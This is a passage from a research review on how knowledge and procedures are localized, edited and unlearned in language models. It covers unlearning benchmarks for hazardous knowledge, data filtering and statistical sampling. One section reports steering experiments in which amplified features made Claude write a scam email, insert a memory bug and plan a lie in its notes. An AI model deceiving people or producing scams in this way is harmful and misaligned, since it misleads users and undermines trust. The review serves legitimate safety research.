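| Matched control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 |

The control shows that not every removal of this size has this effect. The region also seems to hold something more general than one programming language, since the researchers found it using ten languages other than Python, and the programming test was in Python.

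But the region is not specific to programming, since mathematics scores also fell by more than 60 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics fell by only 13 points, so the overlap differs between models. A single misplaced bracket also makes a program fail the test, so a score of zero could mean that the model can no longer write valid code, even if it still knows how to solve the problem. Half a percent of an 8-billion-parameter model is still tens of millions of weights, a much less definite location than the single matrix that, according to ROME, can hold an edited fact.

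Neurons for individual programming languages overlap too. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that fewer than 0.7% of neurons were specific to any one language, but removing the C++ neurons from Llama-3.1-8B cut its performance in Java by 35.8%. Removing the Python neurons cut JavaScript performance by 77.6% in the same model but had a negligible effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

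Tests on unrelated abilities are essential in this kind of experiment. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that switching off as few as three neurons could make a model with billions of parameters score zero on mathematics, programming and factual questions. A researcher who tested only programming could have mistaken these three for programming neurons.

### Reasoning in several steps

When researchers break reasoning into steps, they often find small sets of components behind individual decisions but a less definite basis for the reasoning as a whole. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that write out logical deductions. At each step, the model must choose a premise, decide whether it has enough premises, and choose a rule. They located attention heads that influenced these decisions. The heads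 that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more distributed. Heads sensitive to the order of the steps, which reflects the overall strategy, had weaker effects that varied between models and prompts.

Models also seem to use the same information across more layers when problems are harder. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tokens stating the facts mattered mainly in middle layers, but continued to influence the answer in late layers when a problem required two inferences. A study limited to one-step problems would miss this late-layer influence.

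Simple two-step questions can still have compact explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B and found interpretable clusters of neurons, including one for capitals and one for places in Texas. However, Lindsey and colleagues had already used the Dallas question as a prominent example, and it joins two fact triples.

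### Where procedures come from in the training data

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents behind a model's answers instead of looking inside the model. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a document had been left out of its training data. For two Cohere models, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

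For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. Documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line were among the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents.

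This suggests that the models learned a reusable method, but it does not show whether they store that method compactly or diffusely. A model could learn a procedure from thousands of documents and still store it in one place. Influence also did not always spread more widely across documents for procedures. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, though Ruis and colleagues warn that this could be noise.

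### Editing beyond a single fact

Editing has to meet a stricter standard than tracing, because changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it. If a model is edited to treat Houston as the capital of Texas, it should also answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

ROME's edits may fail on questions that don't name the edited subject, because an edit takes effect only when the subject's key arises at the edited layer. The question about Dallas never mentions Texas, so the model has to infer the state. If it does so only after the edited layer, the key never arises there and the edit has no effect.

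*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It analysed how GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, processes 100 two-step questions from MQuAKE, a test set for the consequences of edits. MLPs in layers 0 to 10 contributed strongly, as they do when a model recalls a single fact. A separate group of MLPs was active around layers 17 to 22, where the model may combine the two facts. If so, an edit confined to the early layers could change the answer to a direct question without changing the answer to a two-step one. But contributions averaged over 100 questions do not establish what the later group does, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the layers a tracing method highlights may not be the best ones to edit.

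Changing the intermediate step directly can work, as it did when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. But that intervention changed the model's activity on one prompt, not its weights. A permanent edit would have to work wherever the model reasons about Texas, including on prompts that nobody has traced.

Free text and procedures also need different tests. The standard efficacy score compares the probabilities of two short answers, but a revised explanation of why a bridge collapsed has many correct wordings. If an edit changes the oven temperature in a recipe, the baking time may have to change too, but the ingredients should not. A specificity test that covers only other recipes would miss damage to the rest of the edited recipe, much as CounterFact's test misses damage to other facts about the edited subject.

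None of the experiments on procedures described here rewrites one step of a procedure while keeping the others working. Function vectors and the addition feature switch an operation on for one prompt, and zeroing the coding region disables a whole ability. Rewriting a single step is harder, and the success of ROME and MEMIT with fact triples is little evidence that they could do it.

### How researchers chose the procedures

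The evidence for compact procedures also comes from selected cases. Todd and colleagues describe their tasks as "relatively simple", and their main results use only questions that the model answered correctly after ten examples. They report similar results with the failures included, so the choice of tasks probably matters more than that filter. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem on which the models scored at least 80%, avoided questions with fractional answers, and restricted the linear equations to positive solutions so that the larger model could reach that score. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples that GPT-J got right. Templeton and colleagues looked for advanced features in computer code because it is easy to say exactly what code does, which is less true of negotiating or diagnosing an illness.

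The idea of a compact trigger is the most likely to carry over from facts to procedures. It holds for dozens of tasks and several models, and the addition feature, found with a different method, supports it. The idea that researchers can find the whole procedure in the same small place does not carry over. Counting and mixed tasks are already hard to reconcile with it, even though they take only a few words to complete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their longer tasks were fairly simple and might not represent natural language, where tasks often don't divide cleanly into parts. If performance continues to depend on more tokens and layers as tasks grow longer, leaving out long procedures will make procedures in general look more compact than they are.

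## What the studies can say about dangerous capabilities

The knowledge that safety researchers most want to remove from a model, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network, is mostly of a kind that localization and editing studies leave out. The argument for expecting success anyway is that researchers can find and remove some of what a model knows about a famous person, such as the novelist Stephen King, so they should be able to do the same with the knowledge behind a dangerous capability. This argument has four premises.

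1. A dangerous capability consists of separate pieces of knowledge, much as knowledge of Stephen King consists of facts about him.
2. A model holds those pieces in the same way as facts about famous people, so the methods work equally well on both.
3. A model that has lost the pieces can no longer help with the dangerous task.
4. Researchers can remove the pieces without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary science.

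All four premises could be true of knowledge about Stephen King but false of knowledge about a weapon. The knowledge behind a weapon is technical and little text discusses it, so a sparse autoencoder is less likely to have a feature for it. That doesn't refute the second premise, because studies of editing disagree about whether obscure facts are harder to change. The fourth premise looks weaker, because most parts of the knowledge behind a weapon are harmless. Someone working with a dangerous microbe needs many of the skills a student learns by growing yeast, and removing all of them would also remove much of ordinary biology.

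Dangerous tasks also take several steps, which makes the knowledge harder to trace but may make the capability easier to break. Suppose a task requires ten pieces of knowledge, and an unlearning method has a 50% chance of removing each one independently. The model would keep all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, even though the method would look mediocre on a test that scores each fact separately. But this assumes that losing any one piece blocks the task. The model may still be able to help if it can infer the missing piece from the other nine, or if the user already knows it.

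### Features for dangerous topics

Finding a feature for a dangerous topic does not show that a model can do anything dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were active on text about biological weapons, deception, betrayal and software backdoors. They warn of a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model learns from many stories about traitors and killer robots, so it should have such features whether or not it would betray anyone.

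Some of these features affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers set a feature for insecure code to five times its normal maximum, Claude introduced a memory bug into a program that it otherwise wrote without one. Strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which it would normally decline to do, and strengthening a feature for secrecy made it plan a lie in its working notes.

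These experiments are mainly evidence about dispositions. Strengthening one direction in Claude's activity led it to write a scam email, but this could hardly have taught it how, so Claude must already have been able to write one. To show that an ability depends on a feature, researchers would have to suppress the feature and find that the model fails at the task for some reason other than refusing. Templeton and colleagues leave to future work the similar question of which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on weapons. They also say their results do not show that any of the features is useful for safety.

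Published lists of safety-related features are a poor guide to what a dictionary contains. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, compares 22 such features listed for the 1-million-feature dictionary with those listed for the 34-million-feature dictionary. Only seven have a counterpart there. A commenter objected that the lists were probably not exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance that the larger dictionary had at least some of the missing features.

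### What the unlearning benchmarks sample

Three test sets appear often in unlearning research, and they sample very different knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also compare the result with a model that never saw the pairs to be forgotten, which is impossible for most real knowledge.

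Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They doubted that forgetting a president or a pop star makes sense, and were more optimistic about removing people who rarely appear in the training data. But none of the four methods they tested was effective.

TOFU doesn't test the removal of knowledge that a model picks up during its original training and connects with everything else it learns. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared knowledge from the original training with knowledge that researchers had added by fine-tuning, in models that handle both images and text. During unlearning, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly. Dangerous knowledge would usually come from the original training, so results on invented authors may make it look easier to remove than it is.

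In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used real people. They chose the 200 famous people with the most Wikipedia page views and had GPT-4 write questions based on each person's page. They kept only the questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, so the test set is filtered for both fame and known facts. Some later studies narrow the set further. *RepSelect* (2026) and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both try to remove knowledge of only the ten most popular people on the list.

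Jin and colleagues chose people rather than abilities as the subjects for a model to forget, because it is clearer what a model should forget about a person. This choice makes their test more reliable, but it leaves out one of the main difficulties with dangerous knowledge, which is that it has no clear boundary with ordinary science.

Of the three, only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark samples knowledge related to weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology, computer security and chemistry. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover its precursors, components and closely related topics. Other experts flagged questions that still seemed too sensitive, and the team removed them.

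This filter deliberately excludes the most important questions, but the team checked its effect by keeping 122 of the excluded biology questions private and testing two models on them before and after unlearning. Each time, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. Leaving out the most sensitive questions therefore seems to have caused little bias, although with only 122 of them the margin of error is eight or nine percentage points. The private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check cannot show whether the result extends to carrying out a procedure.

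Another weakness of the format is that a model could do fairly well without knowing any of the biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, whereas random guessing scores 25%. They built a stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

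A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help someone cause harm. That inference is safer for an unaltered model than for one that researchers have just trained to do badly on this kind of material.

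### Removal from one kind of knowledge to another

The WMDP paper also introduced CUT, an unlearning method that shifts a model's activity on hazardous text and penalizes any change on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after CUT. Every question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Computer attacks | General knowledge |
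|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

These results support the argument by extension, since CUT sharply reduced scores on technical questions and did little damage to general knowledge on average. But Zephyr-7B's scores on introductory virology and computer security fell steeply, even though it kept most of its college biology and computer science. CUT had trouble with the boundary that RWKU avoids. After CUT, scores on the technical biology questions were also far below the 46% available from answer length alone, which suggests that the method disrupted how the models handle such questions as well as what they know.

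*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also supports the argument. It applied one method, which redirects a model's activity without changing its weights, to both TOFU and WMDP. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the computer-security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while general knowledge fell by less than a point. The paper suggests that suppressing memorized facts and suppressing capabilities may involve a shared mechanism. However, the researchers had to choose the layer and strength of the intervention again for the new model, and the choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU. The same technique can therefore work on both invented authors and hazardous knowledge, but it may have to be applied at a different layer.

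Other comparisons show that success depends on what researchers try to remove. *GONE* (2026) found common-sense relations significantly harder to remove from Llama 3 8B than specific facts from Wikidata. One method did remove them, but apparently by breaking the model's ability to answer any questions about the concepts. Many tasks rely on common sense, as they do on basic laboratory science, and it is neither technical nor rare. The result is therefore more relevant to the harmless parts of a dangerous capability than to the specialized ones.

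Even simple biographical facts differ in how well a model unlearns them. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), one method reduced Qwen3-8B's score on questions about names from 51.0% to 1.7%, and on questions about genre from 52.6% to 3.8%, but the model still scored 31.0% on questions about parents and family. A benchmark made up mostly of questions about names would have made this method look much more effective than it is.

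Results also vary between models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) combined forgetting on WMDP and retained general knowledge into one score. RMU, a widely used method, raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 in Mistral-7B, but by no more than 0.01 in Llama, Qwen and Olmo models of similar size.

### Removing knowledge from part of a model

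If hazardous knowledge were stored in a small part of a model, researchers could remove it by changing only that part. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tested this on WMDP questions in three models. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped the model's activity between the two, one component at a time, to see which components changed the model's preference for the right answer.

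The most influential 20% of components accounted for 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma 3 4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini. If every component mattered equally, their share would be 20%, although ranking noisy estimates would push it up a little. The effects are concentrated, but around half of the total comes from components outside the top 20%. Das and Roy conclude that the capability is not strictly localized.

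The paired questions also limit what the method can find. Anything that both questions require, such as general biology, largely cancels out when researchers swap the activity. The method therefore mainly detects the difference between a hazardous question and its harmless partner, which could be compact even if the whole capability is not.

The method edits only the selected region and avoids changes that would affect ordinary abilities. It reduced Qwen3-8B's average score on the hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its performance on other tests. A standard method that changes the whole model lowered the score to 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its other performance. Localization therefore made the removal more precise but not complete, since 38.9% is still 14 points above chance, more than a third of the original margin.

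### Filtering the training data

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) notes that knowledge removed from a trained model can often be recovered. Filtering the training data avoids this problem by keeping the knowledge out from the start, and it doesn't require anyone to know where a model would have stored it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance and higher than models treated with a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. The researchers saw no loss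 of unrelated abilities. The filtering also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as the post-training methods did.

Filtering still didn't remove everything the capability depends on. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models a passage containing the answer to each question. The filtered models did well. This is direct evidence against the third premise, because a capability combines specific knowledge with general skills, and a model that has lost only the knowledge can still read and apply facts that someone supplies. The post-training method did prevent the models from using the passages, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering.

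These results also depend on how the researchers chose the hazardous text. They took their list of terms from a collection of papers assembled by the WMDP team, which had used similar papers to write its biology questions. Because the filter and the test share a source, the filter may work less well on hazardous knowledge that the WMDP team did not include. The models were also small, with modest abilities, but filtering may still work on larger ones. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, becomes more effective as models get larger.

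A third approach creates a location for hazardous knowledge instead of searching for one. During training, researchers let text about a hazardous subject change only designated weights, which they delete afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that this method can tolerate some labelling mistakes, because part of what a model learns from a hazardous document mislabelled as safe still ends up in the designated weights. An ordinary filter lets the whole document through. If the approach works, it shows that a model can hold hazardous knowledge compactly when trained to, but not that ordinary models do.

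### Refusal and other dispositions

The best evidence that interpretability methods extend to safety comes from behaviour such as refusal. Researchers have found "refusal directions", single directions in a model's activations that distinguish requests it refuses from requests it answers. Refusal is unlike the easy cases that fill editing benchmarks, which are facts about famous people written as subject-relation-object triples, so concepts outside those benchmarks can also have a compact structure.

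Whether a model refuses a dangerous request doesn't show whether it is capable of fulfilling it. One model may refuse to explain something it knows in detail, and another may try to help and get everything wrong. Refusal is also a choice between two outcomes, which a single direction can easily represent. Such a direction resembles a function vector, which can trigger a task without containing the steps.

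Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make an illegal drug and looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. They found a general feature for harm, which was also active on text about credit-card theft, violence and abuse. Such a feature can help the model recognize a request it should decline, but it is much too general to contain the chemistry needed to make the drug.

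Filtering experiments also suggest that removing training data affects knowledge and dispositions differently. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text, unlike removing text about biological threats, has not reliably made models safer and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect the difference arises because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular.

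Refusal may not be typical of dispositions. Atil and colleagues trained probes to detect toxicity at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the direction changed substantially from layer to layer. At the layer they examined most closely, many dimensions contributed to it. An unlearning objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while one aimed at several layers reduced it by 6% to 24%. A researcher who studied only refusal could easily conclude that all safety-relevant behaviour is represented by one direction.

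The evidence from refusal is more relevant to risks that depend on what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users, than to risks from its knowledge of weapons. Even for risks that depend on a model's tendencies, a direction found in one version of the model may not hold in the next. Du and others, cited by Atil and colleagues, found that further training substantially changed refusal directions but left the locations of factual knowledge largely stable.

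## Sampling and reporting methods that would reduce the bias

Facts about weapons make up a tiny share of the facts a language model stores, and few people ask about them. If a study weights every fact equally, or by how often people ask about it, an unlearning method could fail on all the weapons facts with little effect on its average score. Researchers therefore have to decide what the average should represent before they choose which items to sample.

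### Choosing the population

Rivers show how much this choice matters. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* counts 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, and 81 of them, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande, received a third of the page views in 2024.

Suppose an editing method succeeds on 90% of facts about those 81 famous rivers and 60% of facts about the others. If every river counts equally, the famous ones are 0.2% of the population and the average success rate is 60.1%. If each river is weighted by its page views, a rough guide to how often people ask about it, the average is 70%. If the developers care mainly about flood warnings, and the method succeeds on only 45% of facts about the 500 rivers that most threaten towns, the average weighted by potential harm is close to 45%.

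A company that wants few of its users to see an outdated answer needs the 70% figure, while a scientist studying how the model stores facts about rivers in general needs the 60.1% figure. A convenience sample of well-known rivers does not provide either figure.

For severe harms, even a weighted average may be the wrong summary, because removing a hundred harmless facts cleanly does not make up for leaving one usable weapon recipe in the model. Reporting the lowest success rate among the hazardous topics would be more informative.

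### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample of 1,000 rivers would contain about two of the 81 famous ones, too few to compare with the rest. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number of items at random from each.

The RiDiC dataset samples rivers, natural disasters and car models by popularity. It divides each class by page views into a head, a middle and a tail, each with a third of the views. The targets were 100 entities from the head, 200 from the middle and 700 from the tail. The heads contained only 81 rivers and 20 disasters, so the dataset includes all of those and more entities from the tail.

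The tiers depend on the measure of popularity. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters, so an earthquake in the head tier by English views could easily be in the tail tier by Chinese views. Counting mentions in a model's own training data would be better. *LMEnt* (2025) makes this possible for 12 small models by providing their training data with each entity's mentions marked.

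Researchers can also stratify by subject. In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that results from editing benchmarks with few domains and relations may not hold more widely. They used keywords to find Wikidata entities in 25 domains and drew 30,000 from each, lowering an entity's chance of selection if it resembled those already drawn. They then picked one fact at random for each entity. The benchmark has about 311,000 entries.

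A balanced sample like this is good for comparing domains, but it doesn't represent Wikidata as a whole, because small domains get as many draws as large ones. An overall average would need weights, which are hard to calculate when each entity's chance of selection depends on which entities were drawn before it. Drawing one fact per entity also gives the Yangtze no more weight than a minor stream, although the model probably stores many more facts about the Yangtze.

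Giordano and Razniewski use both designs. Their main sample is 10,000 random Wikipedia titles that passed their filters, which suits overall averages, and a separate set has 100 entities in each of ten domains, which suits comparisons.

Stratifying by kind of knowledge is harder. UniEdit covers 25 domains, but every item in it began as a Wikidata triple, so it has no procedures. There is no equivalent of Wikidata for procedures, but researchers could draw them from how-to guides, textbook exercises or records of user requests. They could then sort items into single facts, two-step inferences, short procedures and long procedures. Crossing those four kinds with 25 domains and three popularity tiers gives 300 groups, so in most studies researchers will have to choose which differences matter for their question.

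### Reweighting a lopsided sample

If a study has oversampled famous subjects, researchers can correct the average by weighting each item by its tier's share of the population divided by its tier's share of the sample. The table shows an invented study of 1,000 items.

| Tier | Share of population | Items in sample | Success rate | Weight per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10% | 700 | 90% | 0.14 |
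| Middle | 30% | 200 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Tail | 60% | 100 | 50% | 6 |

The raw average is 83%. The reweighted average multiplies each tier's success rate by its share of the population:

$$0.1 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 75 + 0.6 \times 50 = 61.5\%$$

The original sample therefore overstated success by 21.5 points. Correcting this makes the estimate less precise, because one tail item now counts as much as 42 head items. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$:

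$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} \approx 246$$

The thousand items give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 246, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. If the researchers had drawn 100, 300 and 600 items from the three tiers, the margin would have been about 3 points. Equal numbers from each tier would have given a margin of about 3.5 points and made the tiers easier to compare, so a study can often support such comparisons with little loss of precision in the overall estimate.

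Reweighting assumes that the sampled items in a tier resemble the unsampled ones. If the 100 tail items are all facts that the model answered correctly on one prompt, giving them more weight still leaves out the tail facts that the model stores but answered incorrectly.

Reweighting fails for a kind of knowledge that nobody sampled. If procedures make up 20% of the target population but the study tested only facts, the weight for procedures would be 20% divided by zero. The 61.5% success rate then describes only the other 80% of the population, and the rate for procedures cannot be calculated from the sample.

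### Bounds for items nobody measured

Researchers can still work out how much the missing items could matter. Let $p$ be the share of the population they measured and $\bar{Y}_{\text{in}}$ the success rate on that share. At worst, every missing item fails, and at best, every one succeeds:

$$p\,\bar{Y}_{\text{in}} \;\le\; \bar{Y}_{\text{all}} \;\le\; p\,\bar{Y}_{\text{in}} + (1-p)$$

In the earlier example of 500 known facts, the study measured 60% of the items and 80% of those succeeded, so the population rate must lie between 48% and 88%. The true rate was 68%. In the example with no procedures, the bounds are 49.2% and 69.2%.

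Such wide bounds can still settle a question. Hase and colleagues found concentrated tracing effects for 74 of the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, out of about 2,000 they tried. Suppose GPT-J also encoded a quarter of the facts it got wrong, about 337. The share of encoded facts with concentrated effects would then lie between about 7% and 42%. Even if all 337 had concentrated effects, it would still be true that most of the encoded facts lack a sharp causal location under this criterion. That conclusion would fail only if GPT-J encoded more than about 500 of the facts it got wrong and nearly all of those had concentrated effects.

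Researchers can narrow the range by following up a few of the missing items. In the 500-fact example, they could draw 50 of the 200 missed facts at random and test them with better prompts. If 25 of the 50 localized, the estimate for the whole population would be 68%, give or take about 6 points.

### Facts that share a relation

Ten thousand facts provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent observations if they share a few relations. The largest group of factual examples in *KLoB* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that locate facts, has 13,675 items but only 32 relations. Facts with the same relation use the same templates and the same type of answer, so a method that does badly on one fact may do badly on hundreds.

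A single word shared by some of the prompts can substantially change a test's result. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on 300 indirect object identification prompts in which one person hands another one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Its overall accuracy was 79.7%, but a researcher whose list left out keys would have reported 92.5%.

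The usual correction for this kind of dependence is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of facts, $m$ is the number per relation, and $\rho$ measures how much more alike two results are when they share a relation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, found a $\rho$ of 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The value for relations could be quite different, but if it were 0.27, the 13,675 examples in KLoB would be worth about 118 independent ones. Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 would reduce them to about 600. With 32 relations and a $\rho$ of 0.27, no number of extra facts could raise the effective sample above 119, whereas adding new relations would.

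*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) discusses the underlying mistake, which psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers make this mistake when they treat the items in an experiment as the only ones that exist, even though they want to draw conclusions about other items.

Researchers can avoid it by treating relations as sampled too. The simplest way is to bootstrap by relation, which means drawing whole relations from the dataset at random with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating this many times to see how much it varies. The other is a mixed-effects model. For fact $i$ with relation $r$,

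$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_r, \qquad u_r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x_i$ could be the subject's popularity, and $u_r$ is how much easier or harder the relation is than average. A large $\sigma$ means success depends heavily on the relation, so results on 32 relations may be poor predictors of the result on a 33rd. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses this type of model for mathematics problems, with separate terms for the problem template, the language and the model being tested.

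These calculations assume that the relations resemble a random sample from a larger set, which is doubtful if the researchers picked convenient ones. The researchers could instead draw relations at random from the roughly 2,400 Wikidata properties that Chen and colleagues judged suitable for editing.

The same reasoning applies to models, and most studies test only a few. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) analysed ratings from three models and reported a 95% interval of 0.02 to 4.14 for how much models vary in severity, a two-hundredfold range.

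### Sampling features and circuits

Researchers who sample sparse-autoencoder features at random still have to decide how to weight them. Sampling uniformly gives features that rarely activate the same weight as all the others, while sampling in proportion to activity favors common concepts. To catch concepts that the autoencoder missed, researchers should also draw concepts from an outside list and look for each one among the features.

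Searching all the features for the best match causes a different problem, which is that some will match by chance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 24,576 features to see which were more active when GPT-2 Small failed. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,200 would pass by chance. After they corrected for this, 146 still passed. The strongest was a feature for cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was confusing house keys with encryption.

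Further tests did not support the explanation. Switching the feature off left accuracy on the "keys" prompts as low as before, and when the researchers drew new sets of prompts, the feature was the strongest in only one of five runs. The failure recurred in all five, at rates of 75% to 93%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples and calls for corrections of this kind when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

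Circuits also depend on which prompts researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three standard tasks in three small models. They resampled the prompts 100 times, searched for the circuit again each time, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

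A high score does not rule out selection bias, because every resample came from the same prompts for the same task. A circuit could score 1.0 and still be typical only of tasks that are easy to study.

Researchers can also run the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The equivalent test for a language model is to repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights. If the method finds equally clear structure there, the original finding is not evidence of anything the model learned.

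### Planting knowledge in a model

Researchers cannot fully separate a real entity's fame from its other properties. Paris differs from a small town in size, age and number of recorded facts, as well as in how often people write about it. Researchers who train their own model can invent towns and randomly assign each one to appear 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training data. Any systematic difference in how easily they can trace or edit facts about the towns would then come from frequency.

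Researchers who plant facts in a model to test their localization methods could plant short procedures in the same way, with the same number of examples, and check whether the methods can find both. They could also measure how often a method misses planted knowledge. If a method finds 95% of the facts that researchers forced into one layer, its failure to find a natural fact there is informative, but if it finds only 40%, the failure means little.

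Planted knowledge may behave differently from a model's other knowledge, especially if researchers add it by fine-tuning, because fine-tuned facts can be easier to remove than facts from the original training. LMEnt offers a compromise by using ordinary Wikipedia text in which the count of each entity is known. LMEnt found that the more strongly a model associated two entities, the harder it was to change the fact connecting them through new information in the prompt. This fits the evidence that popular facts can resist editing, although a prompt, unlike an edit, does not change the model's weights.

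### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can guard against cherry-picking by preregistering a study, which means publishing their tasks, filters and success criteria before they see the results.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) applied this approach to localization, using long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction in the model's activity and the thresholds for success, then froze these choices and scored 2,253 new cases. Of 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

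The researchers tested five models on two tasks. In all five, the wrong sign usually became fixed in the last quarter of the layers. But subtracting the direction for that sign corrected 93% of the relevant errors in the most successful combination of model and task, which used Llama-3.3-70B, and 4% in the least successful, which used Phi-4. Phi-4's errors were at least as clearly localized as Llama's. If the researchers had been free to report only the Llama result, finding the right layers would have looked like a reliable way to control a model. The Llama figure is also uncertain, because correcting 13 errors out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 66%.

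Agarwal and colleagues chose sign errors partly because the mistake occurs at one identifiable token, which they call "an unusually clean target". Preregistration does not stop researchers from choosing an easy task. They could prevent this by letting someone else choose the tasks, as with a shared benchmark, or by drawing them at random from a published list.

Other papers have found useful ways to keep the record honest:

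- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as either of the others. Its researchers also trained some models that they left unexamined for a later replication.
- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, post hoc, exploratory or a pilot, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists those that its researchers did not preregister.
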